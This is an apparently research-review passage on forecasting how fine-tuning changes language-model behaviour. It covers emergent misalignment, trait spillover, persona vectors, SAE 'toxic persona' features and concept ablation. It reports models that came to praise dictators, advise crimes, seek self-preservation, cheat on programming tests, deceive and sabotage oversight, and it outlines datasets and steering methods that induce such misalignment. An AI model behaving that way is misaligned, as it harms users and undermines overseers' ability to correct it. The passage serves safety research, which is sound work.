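The forecasters in Pando predicted the decisions of models that already existed. It is harder to predict how a model will behave after training that hasn't happened yet, on subjects the training data doesn't cover. Researchers have tried this from behaviour alone, from directions for chosen traits, and from SAE features.

### Emergent misalignment

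In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In their main control, recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. Someone who examined only the code could not have predicted which dataset would cause the problem.

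The size of the effect depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The size also depends on the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code. They gave the models neutral openings to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run, so even a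 forecaster who knew the model and the dataset could be wrong by chance.

### Spillover between 24 traits

Betley and colleagues found one striking side effect. Hunter and colleagues measured side effects systematically for 24 traits, such as power-seeking, cooperation and caring about animals. They induced each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
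- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded answers showing the trait

They used Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, from before chat training, as well as the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but they didn't apply every method to every model.

*Spillover* is the change in one trait, *B*, after researchers induce another, *A*. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows *B*. The researchers convert each score *s* to

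ℓ(*s*) = log((*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*))

and define

*S*(*A* → *B*) = (average ℓ after inducing *A* − average ℓ before) / *σ*(*B*)

where *σ*(*B*) is the typical variation in ℓ for that trait. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 97 counts about four times as much as a rise from 50 to 57.

Some harmless-sounding traits had worrying side effects in all three models. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on average, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

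The researchers scored each forecasting method by its rank correlation with the measured spillover, across all pairs of different traits. A score of 1 means the method put the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one. The table covers spillover from fine-tuning on example answers.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | What the forecaster needs |
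|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Other models trained on trait *A* |
| A system prompt that asks for trait *A* | 0.58 | Answers from the original model |
| Drift, the average spillover from other traits | 0.58 | The same model trained on other traits |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 | Descriptions of the traits and tests |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 | The same model trained on neutral data |
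| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 | Research on human personality |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 | Answers from the original model |
| Spillover in the other direction, from *B* to *A* | 0.18 | The same model trained on trait *B* |

None of these methods uses a model's internals. Claude made its predictions without access to the results. After all the training was complete, the researchers calculated the forecasts based on other models and on drift, but someone could make the same forecasts before training a new model.

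The score for drift is surprising because that forecast doesn't use trait *A*. Whatever the training examples, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between it and its base version, so fine-tuning seems to undo some of its chat training. A method that scores 0.58 may therefore be using no information about trait *A*, and part of the 0.71 may come from drift that the models share.

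Human psychology predicted some of the most important cases poorly. It suggests that a more cooperative model should also be more agreeable, but cooperation training lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. It also suggests that honesty and humility should fall as narcissism rises. Training on honesty and humility did lower narcissism, by 0.59, but training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the spillover that no method predicted could be due to chance.

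### The same traits in the activations

Hunter and colleagues grouped the traits that rose and fell together in these experiments and found the same three groups in all three models. The first combined narcissism with power-seeking and flattery. In the second, care moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness and spite. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

In an earlier round of experiments, they looked for such structure in the activations of 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. For each version, they measured how far its average activations on 50 neutral prompts had moved from the original model's. A component common to all 24 shifts made up about half of each one's length. Every pair of shifts pointed in somewhat similar directions, even for traits that were opposites in behaviour. After the researchers removed the common component, the shifts for opposite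 traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. The researchers had found six groups of traits in that round's behaviour, but only one, empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

This result is evidence against the simple view that each trait is one direction in the model's activations and that fine-tuning moves the model along it. But the shifts were measured in models that had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how well directions taken from the original model would predict the outcome.

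### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues proposed such directions in 2025 and called them *persona vectors*. Like the refusal direction, a persona vector *v* is the difference between two average activations, in this case over answers that show a character trait and answers that show its opposite. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, because a language model can write the contrasting answers. The researcher computes a vector at each layer and keeps the one that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations.

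To forecast the effect of a dataset, the researcher compares each answer in it with the answer that the untrained model would give to the same prompt, and averages the difference along the trait's direction:

forecast = average of *v* · (*a*(dataset answer) − *a*(model's own answer))

Suppose the answers in a dataset average 3 along the direction for flattery and the model's own answers average 1. The forecast is the difference, 2, so fine-tuning on the dataset should make the model more flattering. If the model's own answers had also averaged 3, the forecast would be zero, because the dataset's answers would be no more flattering than the model's.

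Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where do LLM values come from*, tested this method on 265 values, such as "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". They ranked the values by forecast and compared this ranking with the measured changes after training. They also tested a version for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This version uses the difference between the two answers in each pair. Their shorter paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 for the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The calculation uses only the dataset and the model from before that stage, but the test was retrospective because Olmo's developers had already published the trained version.

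Across all their models and datasets, Sun and colleagues found mostly positive correlations but called the results "somewhat inconclusive". For comparison, they replaced the activations with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model uses to represent what a text means. This method does not use the model that is being trained, yet it did better than activations for fine-tuning on example answers, though worse for DPO.

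Activations also predicted better than embeddings on a dataset of buggy code, where some safety-related values declined after fine-tuning. The embeddings represented only harmless-looking programming text and gave no useful forecast, while the activations gave a moderately good one. This case is the most similar to the original discovery of emergent misalignment, and it is where we would most expect a model's internals to help, but it is a single dataset.

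The method has two weaknesses. Many of the 265 values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the change in that tendency would get many values right. The method also predicts only which values will change more than others. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, the forecasts didn't indicate that the models would become openly misaligned.

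Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used persona vectors without looking at the training data. They predicted that training on one value would promote another to the extent that the two values' vectors point the same way. They trained four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, using two training methods, and measured the effects on 66 values. If a model's average score for a value goes from *a* to *a*′, the effect is

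*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) for a rise, and *G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* for a fall

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so *G* is 0.5.

Forecasts from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with these effects, compared with 0.05 for a method that used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the values' written descriptions were. When Liu and colleagues gave the same text-embedding model examples of behaviour instead, its forecasts improved substantially but remained significantly worse than those from activations. Part of the activation-based methods' advantage over descriptions therefore came from using examples, which doesn't require access to a model's internals.

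The similarity of two vectors is the same in both directions, so this method can't predict that *A* will affect *B* more than *B* affects *A*. Liu and colleagues estimate that the best possible method with this limitation would score 0.89. That maximum is hard to interpret because the same calculation would give about 0.7 for a table of random numbers.

Persona vectors also predicted how firmly a model would hold to several values at once. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into each conversation a message that violated those values. Models resisted the message better when the persona vectors in their set were more alike, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions was not significantly related to resistance.

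We can't tell from 0.45 and 0.71 whether persona vectors predict worse than retraining other models. Liu and colleagues studied different traits and models from Hunter and colleagues and measured the changes differently, and neither team tried the other's best method. Liu and colleagues could compare the two methods with the data they have, since they trained the same values into four models.

### SAE features before and after training

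The leading bottom-up study starts from a fine-tuned model and asks what changed inside it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with insecure code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers then searched for the cause in four steps:

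1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on the same 44 prompts and recorded the activations of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted it in the misaligned copies to see whether theirs improved.
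4. They read the texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts meant to make a model play one. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice and who also behave badly in other ways.

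The rise in this feature separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one. The models already existed, and the researchers had chosen the feature for its connection with behaviour they had seen, so this wasn't a forecast. They acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

Two further results are closer to forecasts. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, the feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model. In other tests, this copy was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

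The feature therefore gave a warning that the standard test missed, but only after training. It didn't show how much bad data would make the model misbehave, and anyone who knew of Betley and colleagues' discovery would already have suspected a dataset containing insecure code. A better test would use a dataset that nobody suspects. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by repeating the first two steps without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most, so an auditor could have found them without knowing about the misbehaviour.

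The auditor would still have to decide which of the 100 mattered, and a replication suggests that this is difficult. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared versions of four open models trained on good and bad advice. Most of the features that changed had nothing to do with alignment, and how much a feature changed didn't indicate how strongly it could affect behaviour. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading their descriptions, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so the descriptions did help people who knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

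Vetter and colleagues also tried to use the features in the other direction, to predict behaviour from data. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or style of the examples evidently matters too, so the features alone weren't enough to predict what a model will learn from a text.

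Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026) describes a more successful forecast from data. According to Sun and colleagues, the company uses SAE features to identify what a set of preferred and rejected answers favours before any model is trained on it. Goodfire, which is building the method into a product it sells, reports that this forecast accounts for 90% of the variation in what the model then learned. That figure is not comparable with the rank correlations for persona vectors, and none of these studies tests SAE features and persona vectors on the same training runs.

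### Forecasts from the first training step

Forecasters can also make predictions once training begins. Nadaf calculated the first update that training on insecure code would make to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and how far that update would shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. For each group of prompts, this shift predicted the change over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

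Most of that accuracy came from identifying prompts whose answers were easily changed by training of any kind. Training on the educational version of the code also moved the model towards misaligned answers. In free conversation, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 5% to 8% of the time. The forecast accurately predicted which prompts' answers would change, but it couldn't identify the more harmful dataset.

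*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how models moved along seven trait directions during training. A single combination of the seven accounted for about 79% of the variation between runs. The distance a model had moved along this combination by the end of training helped distinguish misaligned models from others. Developers could use this measurement to detect a problem, but not to predict one before training.

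### Removing a concept during training

If a persona inside the model carries the lesson from bad code to other subjects, training the model without access to that persona should prevent emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with *concept ablation fine-tuning*. Researchers find directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, and remove them while the model trains:

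*a*′ = *a* − *VV*ᵀ*a*

Here the columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concepts. The model can still learn the task, but only by using the activations that remain. This is a harder test of an explanation than comparing models that have already been trained, because the explanation must predict how a model that doesn't yet exist will behave.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tried. It requires a trained SAE for each model and someone to interpret the SAE's features and recognise the unwanted concept in advance.

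Nadaf ran a similar experiment with directions found from the top down. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the original model identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking, and Nadaf used them to find the persona directions. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

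The directions clearly affect what the model learns, but the experiment doesn't show that removing them during training changes only how that learning generalises to other subjects. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so it may have become unable to play a bad adviser on any subject. Removing the directions after training was less effective, eliminating only about a third of the model's misaligned answers.

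Developers can sometimes get a similar benefit without looking inside the model, by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein tested saved versions of their models from different points in training. In five of the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. By their account, concept ablation offers a better trade-off between task performance and alignment, but they didn't run both methods on the same models. Early stopping also works only if the developer has a test that detects the misalignment.

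Knowing the right direction doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work as expected. Nadaf describes a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction during training reduced misalignment in two models. But when they instead pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push, though they ran this experiment only once.
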